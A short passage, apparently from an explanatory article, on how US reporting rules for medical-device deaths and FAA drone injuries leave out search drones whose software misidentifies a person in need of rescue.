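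US reporting rules cover only some of these failures. If the software is a medical device, ambulance and rescue services must report any death it may have contributed to within ten working days of learning of it, and manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries within 30 days. These rules don't cover search drones that aren't medical devices. The Federal Aviation Administration requires drone operators to report serious injuries that their aircraft cause, but this doesn't cover a drone that flies normally and mistakes a dying man for a rock.
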